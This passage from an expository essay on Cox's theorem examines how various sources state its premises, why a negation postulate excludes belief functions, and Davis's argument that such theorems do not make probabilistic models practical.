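Snow defended Cox in another way, by denying that Cox had ever made the second claim. In 1999 he complained that later writers had misread Cox's work as requiring beliefs to be represented by a single probability distribution. He wrote that trying to understand Cox through some of his disciples was like "studying Aristotle by reading Ayn Rand". Van Horn answered in *Re: counterexample to cox* that Cox's own views were irrelevant, since ideas must be judged on their merits. Van Horn is right about the theorem. But if Snow is right about Cox, writers who want the stronger conclusion cannot rely on Cox's authority and must themselves defend the premises as obligations.

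### How writers use the theorem

Summaries of Cox's theorem often omit its problematic premises. The entry on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety website, says that any system meeting "certain criteria of reasonableness" must be structurally equivalent to probability theory, but it does not list the criteria. It also presents the theorem, along with the betting argument, as a reason to treat probability as a normative theory of reasoning. A reader cannot tell from the entry that one criterion might be the existence of a dense set of plausibilities, which few people would consider a matter of reasonableness.

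Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, are more careful. They call the result a representation theorem. Given "a certain set of axioms describing the meaning of uncertainty", it shows only that every true-or-false logic under uncertainty is isomorphic to conditional probability theory. This wording allows for rescaling, leaves room for Colyvan's objection, and makes clear that someone with a different idea of uncertainty need not accept the axioms.

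CNRS's *Cox theorem*, a page on Bayesian programming from the French national research center, makes a stronger claim. According to the page, the theorem shows that probability "can be and should be" the way to formalize plausibility. It does state postulates, among them these three:

- Plausibilities are real numbers.
- If there are several correct ways to calculate a plausibility, they give the same result.
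- If new information makes A more plausible, it makes not-A less plausible.

The postulate about not-A excludes belief functions, although it looks harmless. In the example of the cough, the belief in lung cancer rises while the belief in its absence stays at 0.95, which the postulate forbids. The postulate also implies that, for any one statement A, the plausibility of A determines that of not-A. Suppose A were equally plausible on two conditions but not-A were more plausible on one of them. Then, by the postulate applied to not-A, A would be less plausible on that condition, which contradicts the assumption.

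However, the postulate still allows a different rule of negation for each statement, whereas Cox's derivation of the sum rule applies one function f to both A and B. The postulate therefore excludes Shafer's theory but does not imply Cox's axiom.

Even a complete list of premises would not show that probability is practical for a given purpose. Davis (2013), in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, makes this point about automated reasoning and models of human thought. Theorems like Cox's and de Finetti's establish that some probabilistic model exists, but not that a useful one does. For example, if a patient may or may not have each of thirty symptoms, there are 2³⁰ truth assignments, about a billion. The laws require the weights of these assignments to be nonnegative and add up to 1, but they do not provide a way to find or store the weights.
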